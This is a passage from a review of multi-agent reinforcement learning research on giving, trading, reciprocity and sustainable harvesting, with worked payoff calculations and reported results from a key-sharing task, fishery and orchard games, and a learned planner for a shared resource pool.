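Dropping the key brings no immediate reward. The collective reward arrives only after the partner has found the key, carried it to its own door and opened it. Most of the algorithms used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward of 1.0 that comes 50 steps later counts as about 0.6. Early in training, the collective reward usually doesn't come because the partner hasn't yet learned to use the key.

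An agent can also lose reward by dropping the key too early. Suppose half of its drops come before it has opened its own door, and each of these loses it the 0.5 it would have earned. The other half come afterwards, and each earns it 1.0 if the partner uses the key. Ignoring discounting, dropping the key raises the agent's average reward only if the partner uses more than half of the keys dropped after the door is open. Partners seldom do so early in training, so an agent that cannot yet tell the two kinds of drop apart earns more by keeping the key. By the time its partner is competent, the agent may have almost stopped dropping the key.

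Receiving gifts doesn't teach an agent to give, either. The receiver learns that a key on the floor is useful, but nothing it observes shows that its partner chose to leave the key there, so it can't make its own giving depend on what its partner gave.

### Nine algorithms that did worse than chance

Malenfant and Richards ran each algorithm ten times, with 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the grid. All the agents' networks had some memory of earlier steps. The researchers give success rates only in a plot, whose scale runs to about 6% of episodes for the basic task. By the end of training, every algorithm succeeded less often than a policy that picks its actions at random. The table shows what the agents were doing by then.

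| Algorithm | Approach | Opening own doors | Dropping the key | Collective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG | Independent policy-gradient learners | Learned | Rarely | Sometimes, but less than random |
| IPPO | Independent PPO learners | Learned | One agent more as the other less | Sometimes, but less than random |
| MAPPO | PPO with a shared estimate of expected reward | Learned | Almost never | Almost never |
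| SAF | PPO with a learned communication channel | Learned | Almost never | Almost never |
| COMA | Counterfactual baselines | Collapsed | Rarely | Collapsed |
| VDN, QMIX, QTRAN | Value decomposition | Collapsed | Never | Collapsed |
| MAVEN | Value decomposition with broader exploration | Collapsed | Never | Collapsed |

Random agents sometimes open both doors because they accidentally drop the key, much as untrained agents in the orchard accidentally left apples to regrow. Training removed these accidents but did not teach the agents to hand over the key on purpose.

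The failures in the last two rows are weaker evidence about learning to give. Those four algorithms build on Q-learning, and a single deep Q-learner that Malenfant and Richards trained alone, with one key and one door, never got above 50% success, so its difficulty cannot have come from a partner. The MAPPO and SAF failures are more informative because their agents learned to open their doors and then kept the key.

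### What a record of one action changed

The researchers first let each agent observe whether its door was open and whether it held the key. All four algorithms they tested this way (PG, MAPPO, QMIX and COMA) still did worse than random. The researchers then added each agent's last action to its observations, so that an agent with a memory could link dropping the key to a later collective reward.

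This helped only the PG agents, which now reached the collective reward much more often than random agents, though their results varied widely. The plotted scale runs to 50%. MAPPO, QMIX and COMA still failed.

It is not obvious why the last action helped so much. Agents could already tell when they had dropped the key, because the indicator that they were holding it switched off. The new input may have made that information easier to use. Giving agents two or four past actions worked less well than giving them one, while eight or sixteen worked about as well as one. Shuffling the order of eight actions brought success close to zero.

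The results also don't show why PPO agents still failed. Malenfant and Richards suggest that PPO's limit on policy changes may interfere when rewards depend on a partner that is still learning, but they leave the question open. Their PPO agents also had a different kind of network and a lower learning rate than the PG agents.

The successful pairs may have learned fixed roles instead of a general habit of giving. In the standard task, the same agent moves first at every step. When the researchers alternated the first mover between episodes, success fell sharply, and when they chose it at random, success almost disappeared.

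Changing the rewards had mixed effects. An extra reward of 1 for dropping the key after opening the door made the PG agents succeed sooner. A penalty for every step an agent kept holding the key after opening its door was meant to teach agents to give the key up, but they seemed to avoid it altogether. Each step's penalty was at least as large as the reward for opening the door, so an agent that was slow to drop the key did better never to pick it up.

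Both original rewards mattered. Agents rewarded only for opening their own doors never learned to give the key away, and agents given only the collective reward did much worse than agents given both. The smaller reward, for opening their own doors, probably helps because it teaches agents to use a key before their partner's gift can benefit them.

### Allowing for a partner that is still learning

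To make success more reliable, Malenfant and Richards split an agent's expected reward into an individual part and a collective part, J_c. The collective part also depends on the partner's policy, which an ordinary policy-gradient update takes as given. Their version adds a correction,

∇ᵢJ = E[ Q(o, a) ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(a | o) + Ψ ∇ᵢ∇ⱼJ_c ].

The first term is the ordinary update, which makes agent i's actions more likely in proportion to the reward Q it expects from them. The second term estimates how a change in one agent's policy affects what the other can gain from the collective reward, where ∇ᵢ and ∇ⱼ measure the effect of small changes in the two policies. The factor Ψ is one divided by the average log-probability of the episode's final action. Its magnitude is larger when that action is more predictable, which gives the correction more weight.

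A simpler version, *self-correction*, uses only the agent's own policy. The stated justification is that both agents have the same best policy. The agent doesn't need access to its partner's network, but it must know which part of its reward is collective.

In longer runs of 26,000 episodes, all the PG agents with action records reached fairly high success, on a plot whose scale runs to 60%. They differed mainly in stability. Ordinary agents' success varied widely, with sharp spikes, and encouraging more random actions hardly helped after the early episodes. The full correction made results steadier, and self-correction made them steadiest. The researchers also tried LOLA, a 2017 method that accounts for how a partner's learning will respond but requires access to the partner's policy. By the end, LOLA agents succeeded about as often as self-correcting ones, but much less steadily.

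It is clearer that the correction helps than why it does. The derivation treats the collective reward as varying smoothly with the partner's policy, but the reward for opening both doors is fixed and only the chance of getting it varies. Self-correction also contains no information about the partner, so anticipating the partner's learning cannot be the whole explanation.

Reversing the sign of the self-correction term made agents compete for the key and stop dropping it, which suggests that the term pushes them towards giving. It may work partly by putting extra weight on the collective reward. Training ordinary agents with a larger collective reward could test this. The term's value also correlated almost perfectly with success (0.996), but this is weak evidence that the term caused success, because the term is zero whenever there is no collective reward.

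### Giving reward instead of a key

An older line of work lets agents give one another reward directly. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) introduced actions for doing this and reported that they could greatly improve learning in a resource-harvesting task.

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, applied the idea to the stag hunt. Two players choose between hunting a stag together, which earns each of them 2, and foraging, which always earns 1. A player that hunts alone gets a negative payoff r, which the researchers set at −2, −6 or −10. Hunting therefore pays only if the chance that the partner also hunts is above

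(1 − r)/(2 − r),

or 75%, 88% and 92% at the three settings. Learners unsure of their partners often settle for foraging.

A gift in this game takes from the giver exactly what it adds to the receiver. In a single round, giving always leaves the giver worse off. Wang and colleagues prove that players therefore give nothing at equilibrium and that the option to give doesn't change the game's equilibria. Gifts can still affect which equilibrium learning reaches. When agents could give gifts during training, they ended up hunting together more often, and they eventually stopped giving.

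The researchers say this happens because gifts reduce the receiver's risk. But in a single round, the gift arrives whether the receiver hunts or forages, so it cannot change which choice earns the receiver more reward. The benefit must come from how gifts affect learning. In repeated games, an agent could make its gifts depend on what its partner did, which would change the incentives too.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object that attaching gifts to single actions is burdensome, since a strategy has to specify a gift for every combination of actions in every situation. They propose that agents instead commit once, before play, to a reward exchange like the one tested in the orchard. Neither method would supply an incentive that the key task lacks, because a selfish agent already gains by dropping the key after using it. The agent still has to learn that its later reward depends on the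 drop.

### Learning to trade by dropping food

In another experiment, agents learned to give objects when they could see what they got in return. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) trained four independent PPO agents to gather fruit on one side of a grid and greens on the other. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each step on which it eats both foods but only 0.1 if it has just one. It can pick up food or put down half a unit, and the environment has no built-in way to trade.

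Day and night each last 24 steps. Agents in the dark receive a penalty of up to 10 per step, so they learned to spend the night around a small campfire. Fresh food replaces the old each morning no matter how much the agents picked, so this experiment doesn't test stock management either.

For about 45,000 training iterations after learning to forage, the agents sat by the fire without trading. Because they still acted partly at random, they sometimes dropped food by accident. Trading began around iteration 55,000 and eventually reached about nine units of each food over three nights. In four of five runs, the agents formed two regular pairs. Partners stood a square apart, put down half a unit each, and swapped places.

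That distance protected them from being cheated. When Garbus and Pollack took control of one agent and tried to grab food without giving anything in return, or to take back its own offer, the other agent recovered its food every time. A successful trade of half a unit earned about 4.5 in reward, while losing half a unit for nothing reduced reward by only about 0.5. The agents therefore guarded their offers more closely than the direct loss would seem to justify. Their refusal to give food away may have motivated partners to offer something in return.

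Agents in this experiment could see the food on the ground and what each nearby agent carried, and the return gift came within a few steps. They also met the same partners repeatedly, which Garbus and Pollack stress. With no penalty for darkness, agents had little reason to gather. Some dropped food they didn't need, but hardly any gave anything back. Agents with a moderate penalty stayed out longer to collect both foods themselves and also traded less than those facing the full penalty.

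The pairs were less successful at keeping outsiders away. When the researchers made agents interfere with the other pair's trades, the intruders stole food from seven of eight pairs, although some pairs stopped trading after the first theft. In the fifth run, one agent learned to leave some greens for a potential intruder before trading with its partner. When the researchers stopped it from leaving the greens, the intruder moved in and blocked the trade.

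## Harvesting beside exploiters: restraint with and without reciprocity

The food traders could take back an offer when a partner tried to cheat, but a fisher cannot recover fish that another fisher has already caught. It can protect itself against an exploiter only by changing how much it catches after a breach.

### What four restrained fishers leave to a fifth

The GovSim fishery is simple enough that the figures below for an exploiter's gain are calculated from its rules, not measured in an experiment. They assume that no agent can ask for more than 50 tons, as in the version that Bharadwaj and colleagues built.

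If four agents never fish, their over-restraint hands a fifth the whole yield of 50 tons every month.

Now suppose the four always ask for 10 tons each and the fifth asks for 50. The group takes 90 tons, and the remaining 10 grow to 20. Next month the same requests exceed the stock, so each agent gets about 4 of the last 20 tons and the lake is left empty.

The four could instead ask for 10 tons each until somebody takes more, and from then on ask for as much as they can. Game theorists call this rule a *grim trigger*. An agent that breaks the agreement gets 50 tons in the first month, about 4 in the second and nothing after that. An agent that keeps to it gets 10 tons a month for ever. With a monthly discount factor γ, restraint pays a selfish agent if

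10/(1 − γ) > 50 + 4γ.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and collecting terms gives

4γ² + 46γ − 40 > 0,

which holds when γ is above about 0.81. At γ = 0.9, for example, the agent compares 100 tons with 53.6. A smaller breach is worth even less. Taking c tons leaves a lake of 2(60 − c) tons for five agents to empty, so the breach brings in c + 0.4γ(60 − c), which is largest when c is 50.

The threat is credible because once the other four are emptying the lake, an agent that holds back saves no fish. But the threat only works if the game has no known end. If everyone knows which month is the last, nobody has a reason to hold back in that month, so the agreement can also fail in the month before, and so on back to the first.

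The breaker gets the same 54 tons whether the four retaliate or keep asking for 10. In both cases the lake collapses and the breaker loses its future catch, so a patient agent has reason to take only 10. That reason can disappear if the four follow a rule that is better for the fish, such as taking 10 tons each from a full lake and resting whenever it is less than full. The fifth agent can then take 20 tons in the first month, which leaves 40 to grow to 80, and 40 tons in every later month. The lake never fills up, so the other four never fish again.

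| Rule the other four follow | What the fifth agent takes | Worth to the fifth at γ = 0.9 | Worth to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fish | 50 a month | 500 | 0 |
| Take 10 from a full lake, otherwise rest | 20, then 40 a month | 380 | 10 |
| Always ask for 10 | 50, then about 4 | 54 | 14 |
| Ask for 10 until a breach, then for 50 | 50, then about 4 | 54 | 14 |
| Either of the last two rules | 10 a month | 100 | 100 |

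Agents that see only the stock cannot tell whether it has fallen by accident or somebody is keeping it low on purpose. Resting is the right response to an accident, but agents that rest whenever the stock is low will also do so when somebody is keeping it that way. A grim trigger activated by any fall in the stock would make the opposite mistake and empty the lake after a bad month.

### Five copies and two exploiters

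Commons Harvest Open, an orchard game in the test suite Melting Pot 2.0, puts trained agents beside exploiters. Seven agents share six bushes whose apples regrow only near other apples. Each agent sees an image of the part of the map around it and can zap the others.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) tests several algorithms there, placing five copies of each trained agent beside two exploiters. Only the copies' apples count towards the score, which is scaled so that 0 is the return of a random agent and 1 is the return of an exploiter baseline trained for a billion steps.

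| Algorithm | First test scenario | Second test scenario | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| PPO, own reward | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| PPO, everyone's rewards summed | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The agents trained on the team's summed rewards did worst of the three. This doesn't hold for prosocial training in general, since two older baselines with prosocial rewards averaged 0.94 and 0.52. The 1.63 figure is a best case because the researchers, following the rules of a Melting Pot contest, picked the best of ten training runs and then evaluated it 100 times.

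In recorded episodes, the Advantage Alignment agents kept more bushes alive for longer than either kind of PPO agent. Duque and colleagues explain the PPO agents' failures more fully in another test, where two agents divide items that they value differently. Selfish PPO agents claim as much of everything as they can, so they do badly against each other. Agents trained on summed rewards do well together, but a selfish PPO agent exploits them because they never learned to stop cooperating or to retaliate. The same weakness could explain their low score in the orchard, though the researchers did not test this directly.

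### Rewarding a reply

Advantage Alignment is a form of *opponent shaping*, in which an agent tries to influence what the others learn. LOLA, one of the methods tried in the key task, started this line of work. Advantage Alignment assumes that the other agents learn to increase their own returns and choose an action more often the more return they expect from it. An agent can then change a partner's behaviour by changing what the partner's actions lead to. It should leave the partner better off when the partner has treated it well and worse off when the partner has treated it badly.

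To put this into practice, the method changes one quantity in the usual policy-gradient update. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent expected on average in that situation. Ordinary methods make an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …] A₂(t),

where A₂(t) is the partner's advantage at the same step. The bracket adds up the agent's own past advantages, with older ones counting for less, and β sets the weight of the whole term.

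Suppose an action costs the agent 0.5 and benefits its partner by 1, and β and γ are close to 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, then A* is about −0.5 + 2 × 1 = 1.5, and training makes the action more likely. If they add up to −2, A* is about −2.5, and training makes the action less likely. If an action harms the partner, the second term has the opposite sign. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way played much like *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

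In larger groups, the formula multiplies the agent's own history by the sum of all the other agents' advantages, without distinguishing the agents that caused a bad history from those that did not. An agent harmed by two exploiters is therefore pushed to harm its four fellow copies as much as the exploiters, unless its policy learns to tell them apart. Training also uses the other agents' rewards to estimate their advantages.

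Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term disappears once the agents are playing a Nash equilibrium, so it will not disturb a stable outcome, even one in which everyone overharvests.

The behavior agents learned in the orchard depended on β. With β at 0.5, most runs ended with agents eating apples as fast as they could. With β at 1, agents guarded a bush, zapped anyone who came near it and ate from it with moderate restraint. With β at 2, most runs produced agents that moved along set paths and ate only some of the apples on each bush.

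The last group had the highest collective return when everyone behaved that way, but greedy agents exploited it and it did poorly in the test. The bush guards scored 1.63. They resemble the only armed agent in Perolat and colleagues' orchard, which harvested sustainably after driving the others out of its territory. The guards' success is good evidence that they can protect their apples, but weaker evidence that they reciprocate, because they zap every visitor, restrained or greedy.

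### Why ordinary learners seldom find reciprocity

Retaliation usually reduces the reward of the agent that carries it out. The agent recovers this loss only if the others change their behavior, either later in the same episode or, through learning, in future ones. An independent learner treats the others as part of the environment, so it has no reason to give up reward to influence what they will learn.

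Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, trace the problem to the standard reinforcement-learning practice of maximising the return within one episode. If an agent punishes a partner, the partner may change only after one or more learning updates. By then the episode is over, so the punishment gets no credit for the improvement. They add that agents with built-in social preferences can limit the harm they cause but cannot regulate a selfish neighbour.

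Memory lets an agent respond to what happened earlier, which reciprocity requires, but it does not ensure that the agent learns to reciprocate. In the key task of Malenfant and Richards, for instance, a record of the last action helped only one of the four algorithms that received it.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically which rules agents with a one-round memory can settle on. Two Q-learners repeatedly play a *donation game*, in which a player who cooperates loses c and its partner gains a larger amount, b. Each learner sees only what both did in the previous round. A pair of rules is *stable* if learners return to it when their estimates are close to it.

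Always defecting is stable no matter how patient the agents are or how much they explore. Two cooperative rules, grim trigger and *win-stay, lose-shift*, can also be stable. In this version, grim trigger cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

When exploration is very rare, the grim trigger is stable if γ > c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift is stable if γ > c/(b − c). With an exploration rate of ε, the grim trigger needs

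2c / [b(1 − ε)(2 − ε)] < γ < 2c / [(1 − ε)(bε + 2c)],

and win-stay, lose-shift needs

γ > c / [(1 − ε)(b(1 − ε) − c)].

(In both cases ε also has to be below 1 − c/b.) The table applies these formulas to a benefit five times the cost.

| Exploration rate | Grim trigger is stable for γ | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable for γ |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.20 to 1 | above 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 to 0.99 | above 0.26 |
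| 0.1 | 0.23 to 0.89 | above 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 to 0.82 | above 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 to 0.89 | never |

Although patience normally favours cooperation, the grim trigger has an upper limit because exploration sets it off by accident. Both players then defect until they happen to cooperate in the same round. A very patient agent would rather keep cooperating until its partner does so by chance, which would restart the cooperation, than carry out the punishment that the rule prescribes.

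Win-stay, lose-shift recovers much faster. After one accidental defection, both players defect in the next round, then return to cooperation because their moves matched. In simulations with a discount factor of 0.999 and exploration falling to 0.01, agents that began by always defecting usually ended up with this rule. Random variation in their small samples of experience moved them away from constant defection. With larger samples, learners stay longer in whichever stable outcome they start from.

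Such repairs are harder in a fishery. Two players can defect for a round and start again with the same payoffs, but five agents that empty a lake have no fish left to harvest. Their punishment would have to leave enough fish for the stock to recover. For example, everyone could take 15 tons one month and nothing the next.

### How reciprocity wears away

Tit-for-tat, the best-known form of reciprocity, is never stable in this model. The best reply to a partner that plays tit-for-tat is to cooperate after every history if γ is above c/b, and to defect after every history otherwise. A learner that meets a reliable reciprocator and gives future rewards enough weight therefore gains nothing by reciprocating instead of always cooperating.

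If one agent in a cooperating pair stops retaliating, the change is invisible while both keep cooperating, but it leaves the pair open to exploitation. Geng and colleagues found a related drift when agents learned to choose among whole strategies instead of single moves. The population moved from always defecting to tit-for-tat, and then to a more forgiving version. After that, it cycled between the forgiving version, unconditional cooperation and a rule that does the reverse of tit-for-tat. Cooperation stayed close to 100% during the cycle, so the cooperation rate alone would not have shown the changes in strategy.

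The closest that their analysis comes to a shared resource is a donation game with two environments. Cooperation brings a benefit of b_A in the rich environment and a smaller b_B in the poor one. If both players cooperate, the next round takes place in the rich environment, and if either defects, it takes place in the poor one. Each player sees only the current environment. Unconditional cooperation, which is never stable in the ordinary game, becomes stable here when

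γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

and exploration is rare. The decline of the environment does the punishing, much as the collapse of the lake punishes a fifth fisher whose neighbours keep asking for 10 tons.

That protection weakens as groups grow. In a version for k players, each contribution is multiplied by r_A in the rich environment or r_B in the poor one and then shared equally. A defector raises the chance of decline by only 1/k. In the main version of the game, cooperation in both environments is stable only if

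k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B),

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With the values used in the simulations (2.8, 1.2 and a γ of 0.999), the limit is about 4.4 players. Cooperation emerged in groups of three and became rarer in larger ones.

Reputation can help strangers identify defectors. In another version, agents refuse to help partners with a bad reputation and learn whether to help those with a good one. If an agent sees a partner's reputation with probability q, helping partners with a good reputation is stable when γq > c/b, where γ is the discount factor, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the partner. When the benefit is five times the cost and agents are very patient, they need to see reputations only a little more than a fifth of the time. However, it is harder to exclude a defector from a shared resource such as a lake than to refuse to help one.

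All these thresholds also assume that every player is a learner. They show whether learners would drift away from a rule, but not how well the rule does against an exploiter that never changes.

### Two ways of keeping accounts

If agents get no timely reward for shaping others' behaviour, designers can supply one. Zhou and colleagues do this with agents they call *Reciprocators*. Each keeps a running balance of how much a partner has helped or harmed it. To measure the influence of an action, the agent compares the expected return after that action with the average over what the acting agent might have done instead. The balance changes after each step according to

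B(t) = B(t − 1) + (partner's influence on me) − (my influence on partner),

and the Reciprocator receives a bonus of

B(t − 1) × (my influence on partner).

If a partner has raised a Reciprocator's expected return by 2, the balance is 2. If the Reciprocator then raises the partner's return by 1, it earns a bonus of 2 and the balance falls to 1. If the partner has lowered the Reciprocator's return by 2, an action that harms the partner by 1 earns the same bonus and brings the balance from −2 to −1. Subtracting the Reciprocator's own influence from the balance keeps a single helpful or harmful act from being rewarded or punished endlessly.

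The bonus arrives within the episode, so PPO can learn from it without modelling how the partner learns. Zhou and colleagues report that Reciprocators led purely selfish learners to mutually beneficial behaviour and resisted exploitation by more complex opponent-shaping methods. They tested Reciprocators in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a two-agent coin-collecting game. In the coin game, an agent gains 1 from any coin it takes, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is the other agent's colour.

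Neither game has a stock that the players could destroy by punishing each other. A Reciprocator would keep receiving its bonus for punishing an exploiter even if the exploiter could not learn. The method also assumes that agents can observe every action and reward.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, avoid the need for others' rewards by having an agent put itself in its partner's place. The agent learns to predict how the partner will respond to each of its actions. It then swaps the two roles in its own value estimates to approximate what the partner would get. The cooperative estimate is

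Q_C = Q(own action, partner's reply) + α Q(partner's reply, own action).

The same formula with a minus sign gives a hostile estimate, and the agent learns one policy from each estimate. The swap makes sense only if both players have the same actions and the game works similarly for both, although their payoffs can differ.

The agent starts with the cooperative policy. At each step, it compares the value it would expect from a cooperative partner with the value it gets from the partner's actual move, and adds the shortfall to a tally that never drops below zero. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent follows the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then clears the tally and cooperates again.

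The researchers tested the agent with and without the switch, pairing it with a PPO learner in three repeated games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a stag hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the lower bidder gains an extra 2 and the higher bidder loses 2.

| Game | Two PPO agents, average each | Always cooperative agent / its PPO partner | Switching agent and PPO, total | Best possible total |
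|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 0.7 / 3.7 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 2.9 / 3.8 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 7 | 4.9 / 8.5 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the PPO learner took almost everything from an agent that always cooperated. The switching agent taught the same kind of learner to cooperate nearly all the time, even though both started learning together. Training the two policies beforehand and then freezing them raised the total in the Traveler's Dilemma to 19.3.

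These are the clearest results for reciprocity in this section, but they cover only two players. Morri and colleagues chose that setting because an agent then knows who defected and can punish that player. In the fishery, an agent doesn't know who defected and can't direct punishment at a particular player.

### When unconditional cooperation pays

The stag hunt in the table is an exception to the warning about unconditional cooperation. An agent that always weighed its partner's welfare alongside its own earned 2.9 on average, compared with 2 for each agent when two PPO agents played together. Results varied widely between runs, but a higher average makes sense because the best reply to a cooperator in a stag hunt is to cooperate, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is to exploit the cooperator.

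The payoffs show why it helps if even one player cares about the other. Two hunters get 4 each and two foragers 2 each. A lone hunter loses 1, while the forager beside it gets 3. A selfish agent therefore prefers hunting only if the probability p that its partner hunts is above 75%. An agent that adds its partner's reward to its own prefers hunting when

8p + 2(1 − p) > 2p + 4(1 − p),

which requires only 25%. The prosocial agent therefore starts hunting with a partner that a selfish agent would not yet trust. Once it hunts reliably, the selfish partner earns 4 by joining in and 3 by foraging, so it has a reason to learn to hunt. The prosocial agent ends up with 4 as well. It takes a risk at the start but needs no threat to keep the partner hunting.

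Retaliation can even reduce the total reward when the main problem is coordination. Morri and colleagues also paired their agents with PPO in a small two-player version of the river-cleaning game. Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, cleaning earns nothing, and agents can zap each other out of play for five rounds. Two PPO agents collected a total reward of 14. The total was 18 when PPO played with an agent that always cooperated, and 16 when it played with one that could switch from cooperating to retaliating.

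The error ranges overlap, so the order of the last two is uncertain. But the switching agent attempted about twice as many zaps, and each successful zap removed a possible cleaner from the river. It did get its partner to clean somewhat more. The test shows a possible benefit to the pair, but the researchers do not report how much the cooperative agent earned for itself beside PPO, so it is unclear whether that agent shared in the benefit.

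When agents are patient, the fishery partly resembles a stag hunt. At a discount factor of 0.9, a fifth agent does best to request 10 tons if the other four always request 10, and to empty the lake if the others are emptying it. Unconditional restraint can therefore benefit the agent that practices it here too, as long as that agent keeps taking its own share. If the other four never fish, or fish less whenever the stock falls, the fifth can do better by not cooperating.

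A newcomer still has to learn this, and the four firm fishers leave it little room to experiment. Half of the eight catches it can choose from are 20 tons or more. If it takes one of these from a full lake in a single month, the stock falls to 80 tons or less. The lake can then never refill while the others keep asking for 10 tons each, even if the newcomer stops fishing.

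## A pool that survives only if players pay back

In the fishery, agents can help a depleted stock recover by not fishing. Restraint would not work in the game in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), where a shared pool grows only through what the players return to it. Returning resources is more like handing over the key, because a player has to give something up. The players are people, or neural networks that imitate people, and the reinforcement learner is the manager that decides how much each player gets.

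### How the pool refills

Four players share a pool that starts full, with 200 flowers (the unit in the players' instructions). Each round, the manager hands out some or all of the flowers. Each player keeps part of its offer as earnings and repays the rest, and the repayments grow by 40% as they return to the pool. If player i receives eᵢ flowers and repays cᵢ, the pool changes from R to

R′ = min(200, R − Σeᵢ + 1.4Σcᵢ).

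A pool that reaches zero cannot recover.

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, includes an example from the players' screen. The manager hands out all 200 flowers, 50 to each player. The players repay 14, 0, 0 and 28. Those 42 flowers grow to 58.8, which is all the group has for the next round.

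Players cannot save the pool by taking little, because the manager decides how much to offer them. The manager can hold flowers back, but flowers left in the pool do not multiply as fish do. If it handed out nothing, the pool would stay at 58.8.

When the manager hands out everything, the group must repay 1/1.4 of it, about 71%, to keep the pool level. From a full pool of 200 flowers, that means repaying 143 a round and keeping 57, about 14 per player. If all four players keep everything, each gets 50 flowers once and nothing afterwards. If they return every flower, the pool stays full but they earn nothing, and any repayment beyond 143 is wasted because the pool cannot hold more than 200.

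### Equal and proportional shares

Koster and colleagues started with simple rules for dividing the pool. Each rule gives player i

eᵢ = w(R/4) + (1 − w)R(cᵢ/Σcⱼ),

where the c's are the previous round's repayments. At w = 1 everyone gets an equal share, at w = 0 shares are proportional to repayments, and at w = 0.5 the rule is half of each. In the example, equal sharing offers each player 14.7 of the remaining 58.8 flowers. Proportional sharing offers them 19.6, 0, 0 and 39.2.

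Equal sharing gives players little reason to repay. One flower repaid becomes 1.4, but only 0.35 of that comes back to the repayer in the next round, and a player who repaid nothing also gets 0.35.

Under proportional sharing, each player gets back 1.4 times its own repayment as long as the pool is not full. The shared pool then works like four private savings accounts, and no player can benefit from the others' repayments. But a player who repays nothing gets nothing in the next round and can never repay again. A player who repays half of each offer drops out gradually, because its offers shrink by 30% a round, from 50 flowers to less than one in eleven rounds. Players can repay only whole flowers, so from then on that player cannot repay anything either.

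In the first experiment, 640 people played online in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule and 40 under the learned planner described below. Games lasted up to 40 rounds, a number the players did not know.

| How the pool was divided | Lasted 40 rounds with at least one player | Lasted with all four | Gini coefficient (0 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Half equally, half in proportion | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
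| In proportion to repayments | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| By the learned planner | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Equal sharing usually ended with an empty pool, and its Gini coefficient was low because everyone earned little. Proportional sharing preserved the pool more often but never kept all four players in the game, and sometimes only one remained. A lone player with a full pool can keep all 57 flowers a round, four times an equal share, and no longer has to trust anyone. The orchard's only armed agent was in a similar position.

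In simulations, lone survivors repaid on average more than the 71% needed to keep a pool level. Repaying more makes sense while they are rebuilding the pool, but not once it is full.

### A planner that practised on imitations of people

To train a planner, Koster and colleagues first recorded 537 games that people played under various rules. They then trained neural networks with a memory of earlier rounds to predict how much a person would repay, given the current offers, the last repayments and the size of the pool. Four of these networks stood in for people while the planner learned.

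The planner is another neural network with a memory. Each round it divides the pool into five parts, one for each player and one to hold back. Its reward was the total that the players kept over 40 rounds, with no bonus for equality. The researchers trained it only on the imitations, then tested it on 40 new groups of people.

Koster and colleagues report that these groups earned about 150% more than groups under proportional sharing, the best of the simple rules. The pool did not last significantly longer under the planner than under proportional sharing, and the planner kept all four players in the game only a little more often than the half-and-half rule did. Its clearest advantage was combining high earnings with a fairly even split. Among games that lasted to the end, groups that earned more had more equal earnings under the planner but less equal earnings under proportional sharing.

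The planner prolonged the pool's life but did not guarantee its survival. When the researchers let the imitations play for up to 1,000 rounds, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the planner, 105 under proportional sharing and 32 under equal sharing. The standard deviations were nearly as large as the averages.

When flowers were plentiful, the planner shared them fairly equally, and when they were scarce, it favoured players who repaid. The researchers checked that this depended on the pool's size by giving the planner false figures for it. When the figure was a tenth of the real size, the planner divided the pool about as unequally as the proportional rule would. When the figure was too high, it shared more equally.

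The planner also excluded players who failed to repay, but typically for only one to five rounds, after which it made them a larger offer. Proportional sharing excludes such players permanently. Koster and colleagues report that the planner's offers predicted how much players repaid in the same round, and infer that it used generous offers to coax them into repaying. That evidence is weak, because a player who receives a larger offer can repay more flowers without being more generous.

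This planner can retaliate in a way the fishers could not, and without reducing the pool. It observes what each player repaid, so it can withhold flowers from one and give them to the others.

### A rule that players can understand

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that behaves much like the planner. It uses the formula above but lets the weight on equal sharing rise with the pool:

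w = (R/200)²².

The exponent of 22 gave the highest earnings in simulations. It makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full, as these values calculated from the formula show.

| Flowers in the pool | Weight on equal sharing | Offer to a player who repaid nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15 |
| 180 | 10% | 4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | less than 0.1 |

According to the researchers, the delay matters because players who return too early get offers too small for them to participate properly again.

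In a second experiment, with 40 groups per condition, players earned more under the simple rule and the planner than under proportional sharing. Earnings under the simple rule and the planner did not differ significantly, but the simple rule divided them most equally. Koster and colleagues then retrained the imitations and the planner on a larger set of games and tested the new planner and the simple rule with 80 groups each. Players earned somewhat more under the new planner, while the simple rule again divided earnings more equally. The trade-off between earnings and equality also appeared in simulations, where adding a penalty for inequality to the planner's reward lowered total earnings.

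Players rated the simple rule fairer and easier to understand than the planner, and more of them wanted to play under it again. They may have preferred it partly because the researchers explained how it worked but described only the planner's goal.

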